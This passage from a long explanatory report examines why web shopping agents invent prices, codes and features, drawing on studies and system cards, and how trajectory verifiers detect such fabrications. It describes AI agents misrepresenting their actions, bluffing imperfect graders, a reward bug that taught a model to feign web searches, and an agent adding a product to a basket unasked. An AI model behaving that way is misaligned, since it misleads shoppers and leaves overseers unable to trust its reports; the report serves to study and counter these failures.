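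But the agent could often have got the missing fact in one more step. In *Shopping Companion*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-5 agent 200 shopping tasks at the online retailer Lazada. The agent first had to search the user's old conversations for preferences, then find suitable products in a catalogue of about 1.3 million. A catalogue search returned titles and basic details, and the agent could open a product to see its full specifications. The table shows the main cause of each of the 69 failures.

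| Cause | Failed runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified features | 27 (39.1%) | Inferred a product's features, usually from its title, without confirming them on the product's page |
| Different shops | 11 (15.9%) | Combined products from several shops when the voucher required a single shop |
| Too many products | 9 (13.0%) | Recommended several products when the task asked for one |
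| Sourcing errors | 8 (11.6%) | Made up or misattributed specifications and prices that no tool had returned |
| Invented preferences | 7 (10.1%) | Claimed to know what the user liked from fragments of old conversations |
| Skipped steps | 7 (10.1%) | Left out necessary searches and gave placeholder recommendations |

The largest group is claims, such as "ultrasonic" or "pet-safe", that the agent had not checked. Its instructions to open products and compare them with the user's preferences were not enough to prevent this.

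The invented preferences arose in a similar way. The agent searched the old conversations, found a few matching lines, and relied on them without opening the conversation. A web agent would make the same mistake if it took Tarnside's price from the two lines under a search result, where "from £100" may refer to a different size or to last month's price. Yu and colleagues did not test web search results, so it is unknown how often agents make this mistake with them.

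The eight sourcing errors, 4% of the 200 tasks, are the closest match to invented prices. That figure is only a rough guide because it includes real specifications that the agent attached to the wrong product, a language model assigned the causes, and successful runs may also have contained unsupported details.

### Why the model always has something to write

A language model writes one chunk of text at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next chunk, and the software picks one, usually a likely one. Suppose the answer so far is "The code is" and each discount code is a single chunk. The model might give WELCOME10 a 5% chance, RUN10 a 4% chance, and hundreds of other codes smaller chances. The software still has to pick something, and if it picks WELCOME10, the sentence reads the same as it would if that code had a 99% chance.

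By that point it is also late to abstain, because the model in effect committed to answering a few words earlier, when it began with "The code is" instead of "I couldn't find".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* why training on more text doesn't remove such guesses. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only learn a stranger's birthday if the training text includes it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong immediately after that training. A discount code that Tarnside issued this morning does not appear in the training text at all.

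An agent may even replace a value that is on the page with a plausible one. Wang and colleagues describe a question about which team came second in basketball's 2025 Asia Cup. The page listed Australia, China and Iran as the top three, but the agent answered "Japan". They attribute such errors to the model's training knowledge overriding the page, but did not test this explanation. The agent might equally have guessed a likely Asian team. Changing a value in the source and asking again, as Abbas and colleagues do, could help distinguish these two explanations.

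If the override explanation is right, the three-premise argument is incomplete, because the agent had the fact and contradicted it. Giving the agent better access to pages would not prevent such an answer.

Jin and colleagues describe a clearer case of gap-filling. An agent needed to paste a web address it had copied earlier, but the address was missing from the summary of its earlier actions. Instead of using the paste function, the agent typed an address it had made up from text on the current screen. A made-up value can therefore contain real words from a page, which makes it harder to recognise.

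They put this case in a category for agents that, in their phrase, don't know that they don't know, and they say such cases are rare. But their agents mostly had to decide what to tap next, which seldom requires outside knowledge, so this finding doesn't carry over to agents that report prices.

A developer can reward a model for admitting a gap in its information only if something in the model distinguishes such a gap from a fact. OpenAI reports that its models have answered confidently while their written reasoning expressed doubt, which suggests that models make this distinction at least sometimes.

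### Why a guess outscores an honest blank

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so students should never leave a blank. Under this scoring, a guessed discount code with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I found no code" earns 0.

Guessing raises an agent's score when a developer compares whole systems. Suppose a test covers 100 shops that all have a valid code, and the agents can find the code at 60 of them. An agent that abstains at the other 40 scores 60. An agent that guesses at those 40 scores about 62, so it ranks higher even though it also gives out about 38 false codes.

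The same thing can happen during reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's attempts and adjust the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The two lucky guesses score points and the 40 abstentions score none, so training makes the model more likely to guess.

A penalty for wrong answers reverses the result. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the guess averages 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 3 = −2.80. On the 100 shops, the agent that abstains still scores 60, while the one that guesses scores 62 − 38 × 3 = −52. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right and a wrong one costs c points, answering pays only when

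p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c).

With c = 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. With c = 0, it should always answer. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the penalty in their instructions, so that a model can judge how sure it needs to be.

The scoring rule can even determine whether a guess counts as an error. Jin and colleagues call an action aₜ a hallucination if the agent prefers it to the best action a* that the same information allows, and if

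Q(a*) − Q(aₜ) > δ,

where Q is the score the agent can expect after an action and δ is a small tolerance. Under right-or-wrong scoring, guessing WELCOME10 is better than abstaining, so this definition doesn't fault it. With the 3-point penalty, abstaining is worth 2.80 points more, and the same guess becomes a hallucination.

Some tests of web agents use the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Wang and colleagues had a language model score each answer 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong or missing. They also kept only questions answerable from the source pages. Yu and colleagues had two experts confirm that each of their 1,000 tasks had a product the agent could find, and they used 800 of those tasks for training. Answerable tasks are a sensible way to measure whether an agent can find things, but an agent trained only on them never meets one where "I couldn't find it" is the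 right answer.

Published results show how much the scoring rule matters. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety report released with the model, gives results without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In the table below, the share of abstentions is 100% minus the shares of right and wrong answers, and the last column applies the 3-point penalty to OpenAI's figures.

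| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Points per 100 questions with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 55 | 40 | 5 | −65 |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 | −84 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning version | 22 | 26 | 52 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −201 |

o4-mini scores two points higher than GPT-5 mini when only right answers count, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong ones. With a penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5 mini scores higher than all the others, including the full GPT-5. The models might have abstained more if the penalty had applied while they were answering.

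A model that always abstained would score 0 and beat all four, so a penalty has to reflect how much harm an error does. A code that fails at checkout wastes a few seconds of the shopper's time, whereas a false total may lead them to buy from the wrong shop. The agent could also offer a guess and make clear that it is one: "I found no code for Tarnside, but many shops accept WELCOME10." A test that marks answers only as right or wrong gives no credit for making that clear.

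The calculation shows which behaviour a scoring rule favours, but it doesn't prove that scoring causes the fabrications people see in shopping agents. Companies rarely publish the rewards they use in training. Better evidence that scoring has this effect comes from cases where a developer changed the reward.

### Tests with a broken browser

OpenAI made such a change for GPT-5. The company says its earlier reasoning models made up information when a tool such as the web browser was unreliable. It also says that training can teach a model to bluff, because an answer that fools an imperfect grader earns a high reward.

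OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for saying so. In some tasks, the company switched off the browser or made it return error codes. In others, it removed the image that a question was about, or set a programming task that needed network access the model didn't have. It then compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3, counting an answer as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

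| Test | o3 (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers with broken browsing tools | 61 | 11 |
| Deceptive answers about a missing image | 87 | 9 |
| Deceptive answers on programming tasks | 47 | 17 |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model abstained | 44 | 53 |

The browser test comes close to isolating the effect of the incentive. Both models lacked the facts and could write something plausible, yet the share of deceptive answers fell from about three in five with the earlier model to one in nine with GPT-5. GPT-5 was also more capable, so the new rewards may not explain the whole drop.

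The last row suggests that OpenAI's training on particular situations explains much of GPT-5's improvement. The unanswerable questions come from AbstentionBench, a public test of whether models decline questions that are vague, badly posed or impossible to answer. GPT-5 improved by only nine percentage points on this test, far less than in the situations OpenAI had trained it on, and still answered almost half of the questions it should have declined. If greater ability had taught the model to recognise gaps in general, it should have improved more here too.

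The 11% may also be too favourable an estimate for shopping. A disabled browser or an error code is an obvious failure, but the agent gets no error message when Tarnside's page loads normally and its script never inserts the price. In the 2026 experiment on false reports of success, browser agents did much worse with subtle failures than with obvious ones.

Deception was rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI ran an automatic monitor over the models' written reasoning in a large sample of ChatGPT conversations, and the monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. These figures cover many kinds of deception, some minor, and most conversations don't involve a broken tool.

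In its 2026 reports on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated deception differently. It took real conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. This method is better for estimating how common deception is in everyday use, but its results can't be compared with the 11% from the broken browser.

### The training error in GPT-5.1

With GPT-5.1, by contrast, a reward accidentally made the model less honest. In a passage that the forum user Jayjader quoted, OpenAI traces the problem to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. The model learned to use its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "Calculator Hacking" and says it made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour at release.

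The bug presumably gave credit for using the browser, whether or not the model looked anything up. The model could earn that credit with very little work by adding two numbers in the browser. A shopping agent would be doing the equivalent if it opened Tarnside's home page, read nothing useful, and then presented a price as the result of research.

This is good evidence that a faulty reward can produce false signs of research, because the developer found the fault in its own training process. It is weaker evidence about invented prices, because the model OpenAI describes could have given a correct answer even though it falsely indicated that it had searched.

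The episode also shows that a tool call in the trajectory is poor evidence of research unless someone checks what the call returned. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem when they trained a small shopping model. They scored each search by the share of its results that matched the products or conversations the task required, so an irrelevant search scored zero. But this score doesn't measure whether the final answer used the results.

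OpenAI has since added the behaviour to its routine checks. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) lists it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". From the full set of checks, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.4 was unlikely to bring a very significant increase in misaligned behaviour.

### Signs inside the model before it writes

If a model's internal state showed that it was about to invent something, a developer could intervene before it did. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* tests this idea on a related error, in which an agent chooses a page element that doesn't exist, such as a search box on CarMax.

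The researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on live websites and gave it a list of the available actions at each step. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% were not on the list. The invented elements usually had names like "Search", "Explore" or "Find", which suggests that the model had already generated a plan and then named the button the plan required.

They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to predict these errors. The probe gave a usable warning before the model had written any of its reply. Its AUC was 0.80, which means that, given one invented and one valid action, it would rank the invented one as more suspicious 80% of the time.

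One of the two ways the researchers tried to correct the errors was to adjust particular components of the model. Earlier research had suggested that hallucinations arise when the components that process stored knowledge outweigh those that carry information forward from the input, so the researchers weakened the former and strengthened the latter. The best of many settings fixed 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. If the errors arose mainly because these components let stored knowledge outweigh the page, the adjustment should have fixed far more of them.

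The other method, called steering, shifts the model's whole internal state in the direction that the probe associates with valid actions. This fixed up to 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. But steering lost much of its effect when the researchers presented the same list of actions in a different format. The probe had apparently learned something about the list's format as well as about the error.

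Even the 85% needs care, because the benefit depends on how common the error is. The table applies the published rates to 1,000 actions.

| Method | Share invented at the start | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting components | 32.6% | 29 | 16 |
| Steering | 32.6% | 277 | 47 |
| Steering | 4% | 34 | 67 |

The last row is a hypothetical case in which the same rates hold for a model that seldom invents elements. Steering every action of such a model would do more harm than good. A developer would instead have to steer only when the probe raised an alarm, and would depend on the probe's accuracy.

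The study gives a reason to look for a similar warning signal for invented prices, but no evidence that one exists. The model was choosing from a list it had been given, so ordinary software could catch every invented element by checking that list. An agent that reports a price draws on a whole run and may combine several pages, and there is no complete list of permitted answers to check. The study also covers only one model, which has seven billion parameters and is far smaller than the leading commercial models.

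### Will better models end the problem?

We have good reason to expect agents to improve. In Finder and colleagues' tests, newer OpenAI models relied on memory much less than older ones when answering buyers' questions. A stronger agent is also more likely to wait for a page to load, open the product instead of trusting its title, and write down a price before the screenshot disappears. These habits prevent many of the gaps that would force the agent to choose between guessing and abstaining.

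Targeted training can also reduce hallucinations quickly. Jin and colleagues trained three small agents on 9,000 examples to describe the screen before deciding what to do. On a set of error-prone tasks, the share of hallucinated responses fell from 41–58% to 21–25%, according to the most reliable of the AI models they used as judges.

But greater ability doesn't remove every gap. If Tarnside gives a coaching price only by phone, or blocks agents at checkout, a more capable model still lacks the figure, though it can make a better guess. It may know that running shops often charge £4.99 for delivery and report £89.99 where a weaker model would report £85. That guess will be right more often, but harder to recognise as a guess when it is wrong.

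Honesty also doesn't improve automatically with each release. GPT-5.1, the successor to GPT-5, introduced a new form of deception. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. An agent that gives a shopper the delivery charge, the returns policy and a discount code as well as the price has four chances to mislead them instead of one.

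Even the 23% may overstate the new model's improvement. Users had flagged those conversations because earlier models got them wrong, so a different model could do better on them without being more accurate overall. OpenAI estimated that "fabricated facts" became more common with GPT-5.5 in ordinary conversations, though it suspects that some of these cases are false alarms caused by how it removes personal details from conversations before checking them.

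Fabrications will most likely become rarer without disappearing. Suppose a future agent declines to give a total 99 times out of 100 when it can't reach a checkout. The hundredth shopper still gets an invented total and, because fabrications are rare, has less reason to doubt it than a shopper using o3 would have had.

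## Detecting fabrications from the record of a run

To show that an agent made up a price, someone has to search the trajectory, which is the record of the run, and find nothing that supports it. A verifier, a program usually built on a language model, does this automatically. It takes the trajectory of a finished run and judges whether the agent did what the user asked. The task is hard because one run can contain dozens of screenshots, and because the verifier's model, like the agent's, can fill gaps with plausible details.

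Comparing the agent's answer with an answer key would be simpler, but keys for live websites are scarce. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has 643 tasks for 15 popular websites but gives a stable correct answer for only 22.3% of them. The other tasks were open-ended, had too many right answers to list, or involved information that changes, such as a flight price.

Suppose an agent opens Tarnside's product page, which shows a price of £100, and a coupon page, which lists RUN15 for 15% off. It then reports, "I applied RUN15 at checkout, and the total is £85," but it never opened the basket. To catch the fabrication, a verifier has to notice that the run contains no checkout.

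### WebVoyager's judge: the answer and the screenshots

He et al. gave the task, the agent's answer and the last few screenshots to GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images, and asked it whether the agent had completed the task. In 85.3% of cases, its verdict matched that of people who had the whole trajectory.

This judge could easily pass the false report about RUN15. The screenshots show the right shoes, the right price and a real offer, and nothing in them conflicts with the agent's claim that it applied the code. The judge doesn't receive the list of actions, which would show that the agent never typed the code.

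The judge agreed with people less often on harder tasks. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested it on 300 tasks across 136 websites and found average agreement of 73.9% when it ran on GPT-4o and 78.7% on o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They say a main reason was that hallucinations in the agents' answers often led the judge to pass failed runs. They also suspect that such errors contributed to the nearly 90% success rates that some developers had reported on WebVoyager's tasks. When people judged the runs in their own tests, the best agent succeeded 61% of the time.

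### WebJudge: the screenshots without the answer

Xue and colleagues therefore removed the answer from the judge's input. Their verifier, WebJudge, works in three steps:

1. It lists the key points that the task states, such as a location and a minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those that score at least 3.
3. It decides whether the run succeeded from the task, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the full list of actions.

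One of their examples shows why they distrusted the answers. The agent Browser Use had to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, on CarMax. It replied, "Here are some Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood", but its list included a 2017 Honda Civic for $19,998 in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and a 2022 Civic for $26,998 in Murrieta, California. The screenshots confirmed that the cars were not near Kentwood. A judge that relied on the opening sentence would have passed the run.

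Xue and colleagues call this a hallucination. Here it counts as a contradiction, because the locations were on the agent's screen. Another of their examples is closer to a fabrication. A user asked for the most recent health and safety jobs, and the agent said its results were the most recent even though it had never sorted the list by date.

With o4-mini as the underlying model for both judges, WebJudge's verdicts matched human judgments 85.7% of the time, seven percentage points more than those of WebVoyager's judge. WebJudge would probably catch the false report about RUN15, since the list of actions contains no step that enters a code.

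But WebJudge can't catch a false statement at the end of a sound run. If the agent applies RUN15, sees a total of £89.99 and then reports £85, the actions and screenshots show nothing wrong, and the judge's input doesn't include the £85. This matters less for Xue and colleagues' purpose, which was to measure how well agents navigate websites. Some of their agents returned no final answer at all. It matters more for shoppers, because the final answer is what they care about most.

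### The Universal Verifier: criteria first, then evidence

Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft put the answer back in their Universal Verifier (April 2026), but treat it as a set of claims to check. The verifier works as follows:

1. **Write the criteria.** A model turns the task into separate criteria, each worth a number of points, before it receives anything from the run. In early versions, one model call wrote the criteria and scored the run together, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.
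2. **Score the text.** The model scores the run from the agent's actions and words alone, without screenshots.
3. **Rate the screenshots.** It rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
4. **Select the evidence.** For each criterion, it keeps the most relevant screenshots, for example the top five, and notes what each one shows.
5. **Correct the criteria.** It drops any that turned out not to apply, such as "report the seat price" when no flight exists, and notes where the criteria assumed something false about the site.
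6. **Score again with the screenshots.** Where a screenshot conflicts with the agent's account, the screenshot wins. This step uses the five evidence categories, including contradiction and fabrication.
7. **Look for side effects.** In one run, the task was only to compare shipping costs for a car part, and the agent added the part to the basket.
8. **Judge the outcome.** The model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
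9. **Label the errors.** It assigns each error a type and finds the step where it occurred.

The two rounds of scoring are meant to catch hallucinations. A model that has the screenshots from the start may use them to justify a claim that the agent made without support. Scoring the text first records what the agent's own account can justify, and a difference between the two scores marks a claim for closer inspection. In one run, the agent had to find the best men's face wash according to a magazine and buy it on Amazon, but it copied the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron". The mistake was evident only from the screenshots, and the agent lost a point for it.

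Selecting screenshots for each criterion helps a judge find the relevant evidence in a long run. A typical run in Rosset and colleagues' logs had 47 screenshots, and a delivery charge might be visible in only one of them. A judge given only the last few may not see it, and a judge given all 47 at once may overlook it.

For the false report about RUN15, the criteria might be finding a working code and reporting the final price. The most relevant screenshots for the final price would be those of the product page and the coupon page. Neither shows a basket or £85, so the agent would lose most of the points for reporting the price.

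The verifier gives two results. The outcome is a plain success or failure, and the process score is

r = (points earned) / (points available),

counting only the criteria that apply. The agent that found the right AirAsia flights but not the price of a window seat earned 10 points out of 13, or 0.77. That is just below the 0.8 that Rosset and colleagues require for a good process.

Scoring outcome and process separately shows when an agent has honestly abstained. If a CAPTCHA blocks the agent and it says so, it fails on outcome because the user still has no price, but it can earn full marks for process. If it invents a price instead, it fails on both. WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge each give a single verdict, which can't distinguish between these two cases.

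### How well the verdicts match human labels

Rosset and colleagues had in-house experts label 140 runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, and compared each verifier's verdicts with these labels. The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that a verifier passes, and the false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it rejects. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

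κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Verifier | Model | False positive rate | False negative rate | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
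| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

The Universal Verifier passed almost no failed runs and rejected about as many good ones as WebJudge did, but its false positive rate of 0.01 is probably too favourable. The published rates imply that about 59 of the 140 runs were failures, and a verifier that made no mistakes on 59 failures could still pass up to about 5% of failed runs in general. The lead author also developed the verifier over 32 rounds of experiments on these same 140 runs.

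On a second set of 106 runs, labelled by outside annotators, the Universal Verifier had a false positive rate of 0.08, compared with 0.40 for WebJudge and 0.60 for WebVoyager's judge. But the annotators settled these labels after reading the Universal Verifier's verdicts and reasons, which gave it an advantage over the other two.

Rosset and colleagues also say that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. On the second set, the verifier's kappa was 0.58, and the kappa between two annotators was between 0.53 and 0.57. But against the labels that annotators gave before reading its verdicts, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57. The claim therefore holds only if the annotators were right to change their labels after reading the verdicts.

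All these rates measure whether a verifier judges the whole task correctly. A run can also fail because the agent chose the wrong product or gave up too soon, so a false positive rate of 0.01 doesn't mean the verifier finds 99% of fabrications. Rosset and colleagues don't report what share it finds.

### Is it the design or the model?

The Universal Verifier ran on a newer model than the older verifiers did, so Rosset and colleagues also tested the older designs on GPT-5.2. As the table shows, the stronger model made both stricter. WebVoyager's judge passed far fewer failed runs but rejected 44% of the successful ones. WebJudge rejected more than half of the successful runs, and its overall agreement with people fell.

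Another test by Rosset and colleagues only partly supports their conclusion that their verifier's advantage comes from its design. When they ran the Universal Verifier on GPT-4o throughout, it passed 36% of failed runs, not much better than the 45% for WebVoyager's judge on the same model. The design helped more with successful runs: the verifier rejected 12% of them, compared with 24% for WebVoyager's judge. A near-zero false positive rate therefore required a strong model, and the design kept that model from rejecting even more successful runs.

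### What the rates mean for 1,000 runs

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and succeeds at 400. The table applies the rates from the 140 labelled runs.

| Verifier | Real successes passed | False successes passed | Share of passes that are real | Success rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 304 | 270 | 53% | 57.4% |
| WebJudge | 268 | 132 | 67% | 40.0% |
| Universal Verifier | 272 | 6 | 98% | 27.8% |
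| WebVoyager's judge on GPT-5.2 | 224 | 60 | 79% | 28.4% |

Slightly more than half of the runs that WebVoyager's judge passes are real successes, compared with nearly all of those that the Universal Verifier passes. With the less favourable rates from the second set, the Universal Verifier would pass 276 real and 48 false successes, so 85% of its passes would be real.

WebJudge reports exactly the right success rate, 40%, although a third of the runs it passes are failures, because it also rejects as many successes (132) as it passes failures. A verifier can thus estimate an agent's overall success rate accurately while being unreliable on individual answers. The Universal Verifier's passes are reliable, but it greatly underestimates the agent's success rate.

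The value of a pass also depends on how good the agent is. If the agent succeeds at a share p of its tasks, the chance that a passed run is a real success is

p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR],

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. In the set of 106 runs, the published figures imply that the agent succeeded only about one time in six. Even with a false positive rate of 0.08, roughly a third of the Universal Verifier's passes there were false.

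Changing the verifier can affect an agent's measured success rate more than switching to a new model does. On WebVoyager's tasks, GPT-5's success rate was 90.6% under the original judge and 71.0% under the Universal Verifier. Fara-7B's fell from 74.6% to 37.9% with the same change.

Its hallucination counts varied less between three sets of tasks than between the two agents:

| Tasks | GPT-5, hallucinations per run | Fara-7B, hallucinations per run |
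|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Online-Mind2Web (Xue and colleagues' tasks) | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| WebTailBench | 0.50 | 1.08 |

These figures are average counts per run, not the share of runs that contained a hallucination. If the errors fell on runs at random, GPT-5's average of 0.42 would mean that about a third of its runs contained at least one. The counts include contradictions as well as fabrications. Both models date from 2025, and Rosset and colleagues did not have people check the counts, so the counts are a better guide to the difference between the two agents than to how often current agents make things up.

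### What human annotators missed

People also pass runs they should fail. At least two annotators judged each of the 106 runs, and could revise their judgements after reading the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons. They changed 34 outcome judgements, about one in six, 31 of them from success to failure.

One annotator described the pattern as giving too much credit to runs that "looked mostly correct". Besides the UPS services and the weekly cleaning, the annotator gave two examples. In one, an agent looking for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions set all the right filters but chose a car when a cheaper one was visible in the results. In the other, the agent found the names of a set of Brooklyn maps but never gave them to the user. Neither is a fabrication, and the published figures don't show how many of the 31 changes involved fabrication.

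The annotators may have made some of these changes out of deference to the verifier. In 33 of the 34 cases, the annotator moved towards the verifier's verdict, and a detailed explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong. However, the annotator quoted above did confirm the UPS error in the screenshots. A better test would be to show annotators some equally detailed explanations for wrong verdicts and count how many they accept.

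Rosset and colleagues found similar misses in AgentRewardBench, a collection of runs that other researchers had labelled. One of their experts re-examined 30 runs that the original annotators had marked as successful, and rejected that label for eight of them. In one of the eight, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

Human labels are therefore an imperfect standard for fabrications in particular. An annotator who accepts a plausible invented detail marks the run as a success. The evaluation then records a false negative for a verifier that catches the invention and a correct judgment for one that misses it.

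### Finding the step where the error began

A developer who knows that an answer is wrong still has to find where the run went wrong. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can do this. Its January 2026 dataset contains 693 runs by text-based agents, 443 of which ended in a wrong answer.

They define the responsible step by asking what would have happened if the agent had got it right. Let y be the answer that the agent gave, y* the correct answer, and y⁽ᵗ⁾ the answer it would have reached if step t had been corrected. The responsible step is

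t* = min { t : y ≠ y* and y⁽ᵗ⁾ = y* },

the earliest step whose correction would have fixed the answer. Suppose that at step 4 the agent misreads Tarnside's "free delivery over £90" as "free delivery", and at step 7 it reports £85 instead of £89.99. Correcting either step would give the right total, so the rule picks step 4. The developer then knows to improve how the agent reads pages, not how it adds up.

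The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the responsible step in 41.1% of the runs with wrong answers, compared with 32.7% for GPT-5 and 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5's accuracy was 40.3% on runs of up to five steps but 23.9% on runs of eleven or more, and a run on a shopping site can easily be longer than eleven steps.

Models did worst when the error lay in tool use. Five leading commercial models averaged 11.6% on these cases, little better than chance. One type of tool error is failing to make a required call, which leaves no faulty step in the record. An agent makes this error when it never opens the basket and so invents the total.

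Checking the run one step at a time and stopping at the first error raised GPT-5's accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, but more than tripled the text it had to process. The test is harder than everyday use because Liu, Yang and colleagues removed every run on which four AI models had agreed about both the verdict and the step. Human annotators initially agreed on the step only 77.9% of the time.

The *AgentHallu* results apply only indirectly to fabrications, because the paper counts a run as hallucinated when its answer is wrong, whether or not the agent had evidence for it.

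### Using the check to train agents

Developers can also use a verifier's verdicts as the reward in training. Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026), in *WebGym*, did so in January 2026 with nearly 300,000 tasks on live websites. Their verifier passes a run only if it meets two conditions:

- The screenshots confirm every fact that the task requires.
- The screenshots confirm every claim in the agent's answer. The instructions for this check warn the verifier to expect made-up answers.

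The second condition rejected an answer about Whole30, a diet programme. The user had asked which food groups the programme eliminates and why it eliminates each one. The agent listed the groups correctly and gave general reasons, such as identifying food sensitivities. A verifier with only the task description passed the answer. A verifier with detailed criteria rejected it because the screenshots did not explain why the diet excludes each group. A human judge also marked the run as a failure.

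Bai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, only on the runs that the verifier passed. In symbols, training raised

Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ) × 1[R = 1],

where π is the probability that the model gives to its action aₜ after the observations so far, and the last factor is 1 for a passed run and 0 for any other. The model's success rate on websites it had never visited in training rose from 26.2% to 42.9%.

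With this method, every false positive becomes an example for the agent to imitate. At the model's initial success rate, 1,000 runs would include 262 real successes. A judge with the error rates of WebVoyager's would pass 199 of those and 332 failed runs, so more than 60% of the examples would teach the agent to do something wrong, in some cases to invent an answer. With the Universal Verifier's error rates, about 4% of the examples would be failed runs. Bai and colleagues accepted a strict verifier because a developer can make up for rejected good runs by collecting more.

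Their method removes the reward for inventing an answer but doesn't reward abstention. An agent that reports that a CAPTCHA blocked it has not shown the required facts, so its run gets no reward, just like a run with a made-up price. *Fara-1.5* (June 2026) describes a method that can reward honesty. Its developers kept training runs on live websites if the Universal Verifier's process score was at least 0.8, which a blocked agent can reach by reporting the problem.

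It is still unclear whether such training reduces fabrication. Bai and colleagues report success rates, but not how often the agent made unsupported claims before and after training. They also describe only one verifier, so they apparently tested the agent with the same verifier they used to train it. An agent can learn to give wrong answers that its verifier accepts, which is the kind of bluffing that OpenAI described.

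### Missing screenshots

A verifier can only check a claim against what the software saved. Among the agents that Xue and colleagues tested, some saved images of the full page and others saved only the part visible on screen. If an agent reads a delivery charge from the page's text but the screenshot ends above it, its true claim about the charge looks like a fabrication. Developers can prevent this by saving exactly what the agent's model received at each step, including text.

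When the record is inconclusive, a verifier may be able to inspect the device or website itself. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a run in which an agent had to switch on a computer's "Do Not Disturb" mode. The saved screenshots didn't show whether the agent had succeeded, so the verifier took a new one and found a notification still on the desktop. It then checked the system settings with typed commands and concluded that the task had failed.

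*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) turned this approach into a general method. Its verifier treats the agent's statement that it has finished as a claim that can prompt further checks but never counts as proof. Proof has to come from a source such as a screenshot taken after the action, a saved file or a database record. If the evidence is insufficient, the verifier abstains.

The table compares it with an ordinary judge that used the same model but only the supplied observations. Abstentions count as rejections in the false positive rates.

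| Tasks | Ordinary judge, false positive rate | VeriCUA, false positive rate | Runs on which VeriCUA gave a verdict | Accuracy of those verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| Desktop programs | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |

Checking the device roughly halved the false positives, but left about a fifth of the runs undecided. The method would be weaker for an online shop, because a verifier can't search Tarnside's database. It could reopen the product page, but if the price had changed since the run, the page would show only the shoes' current price. The verifier would still need the saved record to check whether the agent reported the price it saw.

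### The cost of checking

The Universal Verifier made 65 model calls for the typical run with 47 screenshots. It used three to write the criteria, check them and score the text, 47 to rate the screenshots, ten to extract evidence and five for the remaining steps. WebVoyager's judge needs one call, and WebJudge would need 49 for the same run, so the Universal Verifier's more detailed checks take only about a third more calls than WebJudge's.

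Most of the cost comes from rating the screenshots. To reduce it, Rosset and colleagues suggest using a smaller model for that step and making all 47 calls at once. Xue and colleagues trained a small model to select screenshots for WebJudge. This cut the calls to a large model to two per run and raised agreement with people from 85.7% to 87.0%. Some claims can be checked without a model. When the prices and coupon rules are known, ordinary code can recalculate the total, as in JD.com's test.

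### Good runs that verifiers reject

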